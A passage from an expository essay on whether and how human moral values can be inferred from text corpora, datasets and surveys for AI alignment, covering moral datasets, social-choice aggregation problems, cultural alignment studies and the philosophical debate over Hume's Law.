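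They then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's answers to the normative question. In every setting, the models trained on factual labels were harsher, more often predicting violations where people saw none. Switching from normative to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. The models were small by current standards, but a larger model trained on the same labels would learn from the same harsh answers.

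The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because wrongly reporting a violation may get someone into trouble, while wrongly calling a skirt short only misdescribes the skirt. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. One test would be to vary the penalty. If the explanation is right, the gap should be wider when a violation means expulsion than when it means a polite reminder.

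All the annotators came from Mechanical Turk, and the gap might differ among school inspectors or landlords. In their "normative" judgements, the annotators decided whether something broke a rule, not whether the rule was a good one, so a person who despises dress codes could still report a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore measured neither endorsement of the rules nor people's own moral views. Their result still suggests that a researcher cannot work out people's moral verdicts from their descriptions of the facts, even when she knows exactly which rule they are applying.

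### Forty-five datasets and where they came from

Many moral datasets come without an explanation of what their labels mean. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 datasets used to test language models' moral judgement, and checks whether each one's makers defined the ethical theory behind it. Even a single sentence saying that justice "handles fairness and equal treatment" counted as a definition. Nine datasets still had a theory that was named but not defined, and eight more had no stated theoretical basis. In three cases the reviewers could not establish whether the data were supposed to show what is right or what people think is right.

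The datasets are also not all independent of each other. The reviewers classified 27 of the 45 as sharing material with other datasets or having served as models for them, and most of these 27 trace back to three collections from 2020 and 2021.

| Dataset | Where the scenarios came from | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Reddit, the "Dear Abby" advice column and crowdworkers' short stories | "Rules of thumb" that crowdworkers wrote for each situation |
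| Scruples | Personal anecdotes on Reddit, and pairs of actions taken from them | Reddit users' verdicts on who was in the wrong, and crowdworkers' choices between two actions |
| ETHICS | Mostly crowdworkers, with some material from Reddit | Answers grouped under justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and common sense |

About 1.5 million of the Norm Bank's judgements derive from Social Chemistry 101. Its crowdworkers wrote rules that combine an action with a judgement, such as "It is rude to arrive late" (an invented example). Clausen and colleagues describe these rules as general cultural norms. But a person can know that her culture condemns lateness without minding it herself, so a rule phrased as a moral claim may be a report of other people's views. Delphi's training turned such rules into unqualified verdicts, which removed any distinction between the crowdworkers' own views and their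 reports of the culture's views.

Parts of ETHICS are meant to represent normative theories, but English-speaking crowdworkers in North America and Britain wrote the examples in those parts. A worker's example for the utilitarian section shows how she understands utilitarianism. It doesn't establish what the theory implies, which is a question for philosophers, or show that she accepts it. The reviewers add that many of the published examples look more like common sense, personal taste or etiquette than moral judgements.

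Later datasets inherit these problems and make them harder to see. The moral questions in MMLU, a widely used test of language models' knowledge, come from ETHICS and ask about moral standards in the United States in 2020. OpenAI had people translate MMLU into other languages, and Global-MMLU took ten of its 14 human-translated languages from that version. A model tested in another language could therefore still be scored on its knowledge of American moral views. Tests built from ETHICS also largely repeat one another, so good scores on five of them are not much stronger evidence than a good score on one.

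Clausen and colleagues recommend building new datasets independently, with philosophers and psychologists involved. They also suggest reporting a model's "agreement" with people rather than the usual "accuracy", which implies that the people were right. For many purposes they prefer to test consistency, such as whether a model gives the same verdict when a question is reworded. This avoids treating crowdworkers as moral authorities, but a model that consistently defended slavery would pass the test.

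### What a Reddit verdict records

All three collections draw on Reddit, particularly the forum r/AmItheAsshole. A user describes a quarrel, perhaps about a wedding invitation or a borrowed car, and asks whether he was in the wrong. Other users reply with verdicts, so researchers can collect thousands of labelled stories at little cost. The replies are often sincere, and anonymous users have less reason to give the respectable answer. The forum is an excellent source for studying how Reddit users judge quarrels.

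It is a poor source for most other populations. Clausen and colleagues describe Reddit's users as mostly young men in North America. These users also choose which posts to reply to, so a count of their verdicts has the same weakness as any count of what people choose to write.

Users also judge who behaved worse in a quarrel after hearing one side of it, which is different from judging whether an act is wrong. A woman who refuses to lend her sister money may be within her rights and still be unkind, and some users will condemn her for the unkindness. The person telling the story has an interest in the outcome and chooses which facts to include. People rarely ask strangers about cases they consider obvious, so disputes about wedding guests are much more common on the forum than cases of murder.

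Researchers change the question again when they reuse the material. For one part of Scruples, they paired actions from the anecdotes at random and asked crowdworkers which was less ethical. Crowdworkers might judge "not inviting my brother to my wedding" less ethical than "returning a car with an empty tank", even if the brother was left out for threatening the bride and every reader of the original story had sided with the person who excluded him. The crowdworkers' answer is a real judgement, but it concerns a seven-word phrase rather than the event that the Reddit users judged.

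### What a well-designed survey can establish

A survey researcher can choose whom to ask and what to ask them, which nobody can do with existing text. A random sample lets her estimate how many people hold a view, including those who never write about it. With honest answers from a random sample of 1,000 adults in Norway, for example, her estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure.

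She can also separate endorsement from description by asking about each directly. In the village where people are said to condemn lending money at interest, she could ask "Do you yourself think it is wrong?" and then "Do most people here think it is wrong?" If 30% said yes to the first and 80% said yes to the second, most villagers would be wrong about their neighbours. A corpus of village letters full of remarks that "one doesn't charge interest" would not have revealed this. She could also let people answer that they have no opinion, or that they don't regard the matter as a moral one, which would have solved the problem in the soy milk example.

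Good surveys of this kind already exist, including the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. Both repeat their questions regularly in many countries, use professional translations, and publish individual answers with details such as age and education, so researchers can see how views differ between groups and change over time. Clausen and colleagues recommend such data over crowdsourced labels for comparing models with people. WorldValuesBench, for example, takes its questions and answers from the World Values Survey.

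Surveys have their own weaknesses. People sometimes give the answer that makes them look good, and may be more tempted to do so in front of an interviewer than on an anonymous website. Those who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree. A short question leaves out details that would matter in a real case, and Balagopalan and colleagues show how much a small change in the question can alter the answers. A researcher who wants to know whether people condemn an act should therefore ask them that, not whether the act has features she expects them to condemn.

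A survey researcher must assume that most people mean what they say, but she can make that assumption safer by promising anonymity, rewording the question for half the sample, and comparing answers given online with answers given in person. If the results differ, she learns something about how far to trust them. She can't run these checks on a pamphlet from 1729, because she has only the words its author chose to print.

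## Whose values count when the texts disagree?

Suppose a researcher has overcome every difficulty so far and knows exactly which moral views each writer in a corpus endorses. She still doesn't know what "human values" are, because the writers disagree. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a society has no single collective moral view. Anyone who wants to base an AI system on society's values has to make three choices:

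- *Standing*: whose views count?
- *Measurement*: how does one find out what each person's view is?
- *Aggregation*: how does one combine the views into a single answer?

Developers cannot leave these choices to the system, because it would need a rule about whose opinions to consult before it could consult anyone. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States, where men first had to vote to let women vote.

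### Who counts

A developer who assembles a corpus gives standing to the people who wrote it, meaning that their values count. Nearly all the writers in a library of books published before 1930 are dead. Whether their values should count depends on why anyone's should. One reason Baum considers is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This excludes the dead and includes children, who will live with the decisions longest. Another is that many people together may judge better than a few. This could include the dead, since Aristotle may have noticed things that living writers have missed. But Baum points out that "better" requires a standard, and that taking the standard from the crowd would be circular. A researcher who keeps the abolitionists' pamphlets and drops the planters' letters because the abolitionists were right has already applied her own moral view.

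Children publish very little, though about a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when Baum wrote. He thinks leaving them out may not matter much if their parents are included, because parents usually look after their children's interests. But parents may not share their children's opinions, and Baum notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Future generations have written nothing, so someone alive would have to speak for them.

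Giving an equal say to adults who write little requires information about posting rates, which the corpus lacks. Without it, people who write more have more influence. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could also manipulate a society's collective values to bias AI systems. If the system learns from a corpus, the easiest way to do this is probably to publish a lot of text.

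Languages with little text raise a similar problem. Suppose a language has 20 million speakers but only a thousandth as much text as English. Its speakers have almost no influence if every word counts equally. Counting every speaker equally gives each surviving document far more weight, and many of those documents may be Bible translations or government notices written by outsiders. A researcher could instead give every language the same weight, much as every American state has two senators, but then each speaker of a small language would count for more than each speaker of a large one.

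### Which of a person's views counts

A single person can also give conflicting evidence about her values. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save fuel, and a designer could defend either as following her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Some of this variation came from what people were discounting, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how the studies measured the rates.

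A writer's sermons may conflict with her diary, or her early work with her late work. Someone who defended slavery at 25 and condemned it at 60 sincerely endorsed each view when she held it. There is more reason to treat the later view as hers, but a researcher who wants to know what people thought in the year she turned 25 needs the earlier one. Some philosophers would prefer the view she would have reached after careful reflection, though this approach has its own problems.

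### Three verdicts, three winners

Suppose the researcher has settled these questions and has reliable answers from 100 people about one act. A dying woman asks whether her estranged son has forgiven her. He hasn't, and a nurse considers saying that he has. The lie could be forbidden, required or merely permitted, meaning that the nurse may tell it or not. People rank the three verdicts as follows:

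| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Forbidden | Permitted | Required |
| 35% | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 25% | Permitted | Required | Forbidden |

Three familiar voting rules give three different results:

- *Most first places.* "Forbidden" wins with 40%, against 35% for "required" and 25% for "permitted".
- *Run-off.* "Permitted" has the fewest first places and drops out. Its supporters prefer "required" to "forbidden", so "required" wins by 60% to 40%.
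- *Pairwise majority.* "Permitted" beats "forbidden" by 60% to 40% and "required" by 65% to 35%, so it wins.

All three rules are reasonable, but each has an awkward consequence here. "Forbidden" gets the most first-place rankings, even though 60% of people rank it last. "Permitted" wins every pairwise contest, but only a quarter of people think it is the right verdict. A researcher who wants the most widely held opinion has a reason to count first places, and one who wants a compromise has a reason to compare pairs. Researchers cannot tell from the rankings which of these they ought to want.

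Pairwise comparison may also produce no winner, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose only three people judge the lie. The first ranks the verdicts forbidden, permitted, required; the second, permitted, required, forbidden; and the third, required, forbidden, permitted. Then "forbidden" beats "permitted", "permitted" beats "required", and "required" beats "forbidden", each by two to one. Someone who thinks all nurses should follow the same policy might well hold the third ranking, even though it looks odd.

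The researcher could try to settle the disagreement by comparing how strongly people feel. She would need a common scale for different people's feelings, and Baum notes that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything, which amounts to infinite strength. The scale can't settle a disagreement between two such people. Text is also poor evidence of how strongly people feel, since some writers use emphatic language even about trivial things.

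Many developers adopt an aggregation rule without stating it. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe that methods for aligning AI with human values often combine people's views implicitly. Next-word training, for example, gives more weight to the views of people who write more.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

A further problem arises when moral claims are logically linked. Three people answer yes or no to three claims about meat:

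| | Killing animals for food is wrong | If killing animals for food is wrong, so is buying meat | Buying meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owen | Yes | No | No |
| Priya | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, which follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. The group could vote on the first two claims and deduce the third, but it would then condemn buying meat, which only Maya thinks is wrong. It could instead vote only on buying meat, but Owen and Priya would approve for incompatible reasons, so the group would have no agreed justification.

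Researchers often put each claim to a separate vote. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi's developers had three crowdworkers assess each of the program's free-text verdicts and treated the majority's answer as correct. If the crowdworkers had voted like Maya, Owen and Priya, Delphi's verdicts could all have been marked correct even though they contradicted each other.

### Whose answers do models resemble?

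Researchers can check whose answers a finished model resembles. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier test of five GPT models against surveys from many countries. All five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In later versions, naming a nationality in the prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries but did not remove the Western lean.

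Differences within countries matter too. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people, and of people in more western countries. A respondent's country predicted this closeness about as well as 15 social characteristics combined, and using both gave much better predictions than either alone. The researchers scored closeness on each question as

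closeness = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

and averaged the scores. This does not show whether a model shares anyone's view. If half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, a model that answers 3 has the same average score as one that answers 1, even though nobody chose 3.

A model's advice may reflect different values from those people report in surveys. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models about ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist each reply was, from 1 to 5. On average, the advice scored 0.76 points higher than the answers of the users' compatriots in the World Values Survey. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist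 than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training text.

A simpler explanation is that Japan had the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries. A model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice would seem too individualist for Nigeria and not individualist enough for Japan. The comparison also makes the doubtful assumption that a score of 4 for advice means the same as a score of 4 calculated from survey answers.

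### Does the language of the question help?

Asking a model questions in Hindi might make its answers better reflect the values of Hindi speakers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured the distance between a model's answer and the spread of local people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer the model came to local people's answers than when it was asked in English with no country named.

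| Model | Local language only | Told the user's country | Told to answer as a local person | Told to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, but still left an average distance of at least 0.27. Some distance is unavoidable because the model gives a single answer to questions on which people disagree. If a country divides evenly between yes and no, either answer is 0.5 away.

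Language affects what models write, but not in a way that reliably reflects its speakers' values. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 political topics in 16 languages. They measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. But the shifts between languages matched cultural values no better than chance, and no language leaned the same way on every topic. All the models received the same translated prompts, so the translator's choice of words may explain part of the effect.

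The systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between prompts in the same language on the same topic, such as whether they asked for a news article or another kind of text. A researcher who uses a single prompt therefore learns little about a model's position.

Other evidence about language is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, reports that models' moral judgements match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings across nine languages whose speakers live with different levels of corruption and press freedom. The ratings differed between languages no more on cases about institutions than on control cases.

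### Models of the past

Models trained only on old text come closest to making the values of the dead count. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. The smaller model, prompted with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, but they show that the models can reproduce the period's prejudices.

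*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) studied Talkie, a larger model trained on English text published before 1930. The researchers turned 12 moral questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences for Talkie and GPT-5.5 to complete. The two models' completions took opposite sides on ten. Talkie's, for instance, described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable". This result exaggerates the general difference between the models, because the researchers chose contested topics. GPT-5.5's completions also took no side in about a third of the initial attempts, so the researchers restricted it to two positions.

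Eight of the questions came from polls first conducted between 1936 and 1969, and Talkie agreed with the majority on five of them. The mismatches may reflect changes in opinion after 1930 or differences between people who published and people who answered polls. Yakura and colleagues warn that surviving text over-represents literate and well-connected people, so Talkie does not show what people in 1930 believed. Some users may still assume it does. After 121 participants talked to Talkie and tried to predict its verdicts, their average rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7.

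People in the past also disagreed with one another. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer as particular kinds of writer would have between 1831 and 1930. One question is how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. An Indian nationalist historian wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had introduced it, while a colonial government report of 1882 gave Macaulay's advocacy a decisive role. A model that gave a single "view of the time" would have to leave out one of these accounts.

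Models trained only on historical text assigned the highest probabilities to authentic answers, but commercial models wrote better answers. None was fully convincing. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found that models represented differences between countries more reliably than cultural change within them.

### Describing disagreement and sampling from it

An AI system could try to reflect disagreement by varying its answers. If 100 nurses asked about the lie, it would tell about 40 that it was forbidden, 35 that it was required and 25 that it was permitted. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are very bad at giving answers in the right proportions, even when they can state the percentages.

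In one test, they asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. They measured such errors with the *total variation distance*, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1:

distance = ½ × Σ |*p*<sub>i</sub> − *q*<sub>i</sub>|

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of people who give answer *i*, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the model's answers that are *i*. If a model's answer to every nurse were that the lie was forbidden, its distance would be ½ × (0.60 + 0.35 + 0.25) = 0.60.

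The same problem appeared with real opinions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew survey questions in the roles of 100 different Americans, and its answers were on average 0.46 away from the real ones. Asking it once per question to estimate the percentage of people giving each answer reduced the distance to 0.22. Choosing roles that matched the actual respondents' age, race, income and so on did not help. Varying the wording and the order of the options reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

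Post-training seems to be largely responsible. On artificial tasks, three small base models had average distances of about 0.2, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for their post-trained versions. GPT-4o is an old model, but five other families of post-trained models showed the same tendency.

A model that always gives its most probable answer in effect applies an aggregation rule that nobody chose. If that is also the answer that more people rank first than any other, every nurse will get the answer that the lie is forbidden, which 60% of people consider the worst verdict. Describing the disagreement is more accurate, but a distance of 0.22 is still substantial, and nobody can check the percentages for a population that has never been surveyed. Even perfect sampling would produce strange advice, because two nurses with the same question could receive opposite instructions.

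### Shared values, open disagreement and deliberation

A developer might avoid choosing between voting rules by keeping only the moral views that nearly everyone shares. If each person's views are consistent, a high enough threshold also prevents the shared views from contradicting each other. Suppose three claims cannot all be true, and more than two thirds of people accept each one. Fewer than a third then reject each claim, so at least one person must accept all three, which no consistent person would do. A threshold above two thirds therefore prevents contradictions like the one about meat, where each majority was exactly two thirds. For *n* such claims, the threshold must be above (*n* − 1)/*n*.

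The developer still has to choose the threshold and the population. A high threshold lets a small minority veto a view, and if she includes enough writers from slaveholding societies, the condemnation of slavery will not qualify as shared. The wording also matters, since nearly everyone would accept "Do not kill without a good reason" while disagreeing about which reasons are good. And she needs a policy for questions people disagree on. No verdict on the nurse's lie has nearly universal support, but a system that therefore leaves the decision to the nurse treats the lie as permitted.

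A developer can also represent the disagreement without resolving it. This is often best for someone who wants information, because she can see how opinion divides and consider the reasons on each side. But the developer must decide which groups to distinguish, and Wightman and colleagues' results suggest that grouping people only by country would be too crude. Naming groups in prompts also has risks. Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which naming a country led models to give stereotyped justifications. The developer must also decide whether a view held by 2% of people deserves as much space as one held by 60%, and whether to present a planter's defence of slavery as one option among others.

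A system that acts cannot leave every disagreement open. A care robot at the woman's bedside either tells the lie or doesn't. The developer could let each user choose, but this gives standing only to users. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers to drive fast, even though the pollution harms other people.

Talat and colleagues argue that people continually form and revise moral views through debate and dissent, so an average of opinions at one moment cannot replace the debate. They do not favour fixed lists of shared values either. In a deliberative procedure, people would exchange reasons before deciding. Owen and Priya would have to explain why they approve of buying meat, and one of them might change their mind. Baum is less confident that discussion improves moral views. Groups can pressure members to conform and favour their own side, and much of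 the best moral philosophy has come from people working largely alone.

The organisers of a deliberation must decide who takes part, what information they receive, who sets the question and when the discussion ends. If the participants still disagree, the organisers also need a voting rule, and the nurse's case shows how much the result can depend on that rule. A corpus can supply arguments from earlier debates, such as those over abolition. But participants who have died cannot answer new objections, and the record does not show what they would have concluded with more discussion.

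## Do facts about what people endorse settle which values to adopt?

Suppose a researcher has decided whose views count, chosen an aggregation rule and produced an accurate summary of what people endorse. She still has to decide whether a person or an AI system ought to adopt those values, which is the last of the three steps from text to values. A short argument implies that the summary cannot decide this for her:

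1. Whatever a researcher computes from a corpus is descriptive, even if it is a perfect list of what the writers endorse.
2. Descriptive premises alone never entail a normative conclusion.
3. To conclude which values to adopt, she therefore needs a bridging premise, which links what people value to what ought to be done.

Counting sentences like "Slavery is wrong" in a corpus shows only that people wrote them, which doesn't supply a normative premise. If a researcher reads an abolitionist's pamphlet and finds it convincing, she accepts a normative claim because of the pamphlet's reasons, not because of a statistic. Similarly, the verdicts printed by a program like Delphi are evidence of what its annotators would say. The first premise therefore seems safe, but philosophers have long argued about the second.

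### Hume's passage

The second premise is known as *Hume's Law*, after a passage in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complained that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to sentences that all contain "ought" or "ought not". He thought they should explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it.

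Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant that nobody could give such an explanation or only that these writers hadn't. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out in 1959 that Hume seems to make the same move. Hume condemned the "monkish virtues", such as fasting, celibacy and penance, as vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to those who have them and to others. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, replies that Hume was relying on a further moral premise, that any mental quality harmful and disagreeable in this way is a vice. Hume states closely related principles just before he discusses the monks. If Qu is right, this bridging premise makes Hume's argument consistent with his own law.

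### Prior's counterexample

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that the simplest version of Hume's Law is false. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book of the same name by the philosopher Gillian Russell, illustrates Prior's argument with a sentence much like this one: "Either the English often drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot." An "either ... or" sentence is true if at least one of its halves is true, so both of these arguments are valid:

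- The English often drink tea. Therefore, either the English often drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- The English do not often drink tea. Either the English often drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot. Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Hume's Law fails whether the "either ... or" sentence is normative or descriptive. If it is normative, the argument that ends with it has a normative conclusion and a descriptive premise. If it is descriptive, the argument that uses it as a premise has a normative conclusion and only descriptive premises.

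Neither argument could teach anyone how to treat New Zealanders. The first would still be valid if its moral half were replaced with "every New Zealander is a hedgehog." In the second, a person who thinks tea-drinking is rare has no reason to accept the "either ... or" sentence unless she already accepts the part about shooting. But even a trick argument can refute a universal claim, so defenders of the law had to restate it. They could call the sentence "mixed" and exempt it, but Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility*, objects that the law is supposed to stop people from drawing ethical conclusions from any premises outside ethics.

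### Russell's repair

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell classifies sentences by what can change whether they are true, not by whether they contain words like "ought". She uses models from *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. Each model has a set of *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. One is the actual world, and at least one counts as ideal. "It ought to be that *p*" is true if *p* is true in every ideal world, and "It is permissible that *p*" is true if *p* is true in at least one ideal world.

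A sentence is *normative* if it is true in some model but would become false there if different worlds were ideal and nothing else changed. For example, suppose Ann is honest in the actual world, she lies in the only other possible world, and public opinion is the same in both.

| Sentence | Only the honest world is ideal | Only the lying world is ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ann lies. | False | False |
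| Most people think Ann ought to be honest. | True | True |
| Ann ought to be honest. | True | False |
| Ann lies, or she ought to be honest. | True | False |

The last two sentences are normative, including the one that resembles Prior's. The second sentence is the kind of result a perfect study of a corpus would produce. It is descriptive because changing which worlds are ideal cannot make it false.

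Russell gives a short proof that descriptive premises do not entail normative conclusions. It starts with a model in which the premises are true and changing which worlds count as ideal would make the conclusion false. After that change, the premises are still true because they are descriptive, but the conclusion is false, so the premises do not entail it.

The proof needs at least one such model, and Russell's theorem makes an exception for cases where none exists:

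Descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion is true no matter which worlds are ideal.

Prior's first argument falls under the exception. If tea-drinking is common in England, the "either ... or" sentence is true under any moral standard. His second argument is not a counterexample because its premises, taken together, are normative. The exception also covers an argument based on the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. If Ann cannot be in two hospitals at once, she has no obligation to be, under any moral standard.

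Whenever descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion, changing the ideal worlds leaves the premises true, so it must leave the conclusion true as well. The exception therefore covers every possible counterexample, and the theorem, taken literally, rules out no entailment from descriptive premises to normative conclusions. Its value is in describing the cases where such an entailment holds. A normative conclusion that follows from descriptive premises holds under every standard the model allows, so it cannot help anyone choose between standards. A researcher deciding whether to adopt honesty or ruthlessness needs a conclusion that some standards support and others reject, given the same facts. Descriptions of what people endorse do not entail any such conclusion.

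### Does the definition assume the result?

Russell published an earlier version of the theorem with the logician Greg Restall in 2010, and it had no exception. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, found two problems, one of which was a counterexample. "*A* is necessary" entails "*A* is obligatory", because anything true in every possible world is true in every ideal one.

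The other problem, which Vranas thought more serious, concerned sentences such as "Every citizen ought to vote". The earlier definition counted a sentence as normative only if certain changes could make it false starting from *every* model in which it was true. If there are no citizens, this sentence is trivially true, and changing the moral standard cannot make it false. It therefore counted as neither normative nor descriptive, so the theorem did not apply to it. Russell's newer definition requires only one model in which a change of standard makes the sentence false, so the sentence now counts as normative, and the exception handles the counterexample.

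Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, make a more general objection to the 2010 version and to a similar proposal by the philosopher Daniel Singer. They argue that the way these proposals classify sentences does all the work. Suppose each model included a "favoured octopus" that could vary independently of everything else. The same reasoning would prove that sentences unaffected by the choice of octopus never entail sentences that depend on it. The proof about morality is only interesting if moral standards can also vary independently of the facts, and some philosophers deny this:

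- John Searle argued in 1964 that saying "I promise to give you five dollars" in the right circumstances creates an obligation, because of what promising means. If so, a standard under which promises create no obligations is impossible. Woods and Maguire point out that Singer's definition would then class the fact that someone said these words as *normative*.
- Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that some moral claims are true because of the concepts involved, such as that it is wrong to torture people merely because they have inconvenienced you. No possible standard could make this claim false, so Singer's definition would class it as *descriptive*.

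The definitions therefore make a philosopher's view consistent with Hume's Law even if she thinks she has refuted it. Russell's newer theorem faces much the same objection, because it lets any non-empty set of possible worlds be ideal, including worlds full of torture. Russell can reply that her approach was not designed to protect morality. The same general theorem shows that claims about particular things do not entail universal claims, and that claims about the past do not entail claims about the future, with similar exceptions. Few people dispute those limits. Woods and Maguire accept that there is a purely logical gap between facts and morality, but call it "rather uninteresting" because many other kinds of sentence have one too.

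Even an uninteresting gap between "is" and "ought" matters to a researcher who wants to derive values from a corpus. A corpus may show that Bob promised Alice five dollars and how English speakers use the word "promise". Searle's critics dispute whether that usage creates a real obligation or only one that English speakers recognise. The researcher would have to defend Searle's view, and counting more words would not help her do that.

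Pigden raises no objection to the proof in his review of Russell's book. He has published a rival proof, and says that his criticisms can wait until more philosophers have read the book. He does warn that the limit on deriving moral claims does not show that they are neither true nor false, just as the limit on deriving claims about the future does not show this about those claims. Many philosophers hold that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. Pigden says that this is compatible with Hume's Law, because the link between the ordinary facts and the moral ones would not be a truth of logic.

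### Evidence and natural facts

Fossils do not logically entail that dinosaurs existed, but they are excellent evidence for it. Widespread condemnation might likewise be evidence that an act is wrong, even though it does not entail that it is. In terms of odds,

odds of wrongness after the survey = odds before × [*P*(condemned if wrong) / *P*(condemned if not wrong)]

If most people condemn 80% of wrong acts and 20% of permissible ones, learning that they condemn a particular act makes the odds that it is wrong four times as high. If they condemn 50% of each, a survey of what they condemn is no evidence of what is wrong. The survey can't supply these percentages, because the researcher would need to know already which acts are wrong to work them out. She could assume that people are more likely to condemn wrong acts than permissible ones, but this is itself a bridging premise, though a fairly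 modest one. Qu argues that Hume meant to exclude this kind of probabilistic inference as well as strict deduction.

The same difficulty arises with experts. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss a program that learns from the intuitions of professional ethicists. They point out that nobody can check whether those intuitions are usually right without an independent way to identify correct principles. They also cite evidence that ethicists' intuitions are not very different from other people's.

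Russell's theorem also leaves open whether moral facts are a kind of natural fact. Nobody can deduce "The glass contains water" from "The glass contains H<sub>2</sub>O" by logic alone, yet water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Moral wrongness might likewise be the same thing as causing needless suffering, or as breaking rules that everyone would benefit from keeping. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore introduced the term *naturalistic fallacy* for what he saw as the mistake of identifying goodness with a natural property. Kim and colleagues use the term for inferring what is right solely from a description of how things are. Someone who argues that wrongness is a natural property is not making that inference, because the identity is an additional premise.

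Corpus researchers would benefit most if being wrong were the same thing as being condemned by one's society, because a good survey could then settle moral questions. But then slavery would not have been wrong in any society that approved of it, which is a strong reason to reject this identity. Other identities would make different facts relevant. If wrongness is needless suffering, for example, a researcher should study suffering rather than opinions about it.

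*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a further doubt about whether moral knowledge would settle what to do. Any standard of what people "ought" to do has a rival that prescribes different actions, and a person can still ask which to follow. If this is right, people would still have to decide which standard to follow even if wrongness were proven identical to some natural fact.

### Should machines have our values?

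The most obvious bridging premise is that machines ought to have our values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) criticise it in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, as part of a broader argument about AI design. They call a method *mimetic* if it imitates what people do, what they prefer or what they say about values, and *anchored* if it ties a machine's behaviour to values that are worth having for their own sake, such as honesty and fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as lying to a would-be murderer.

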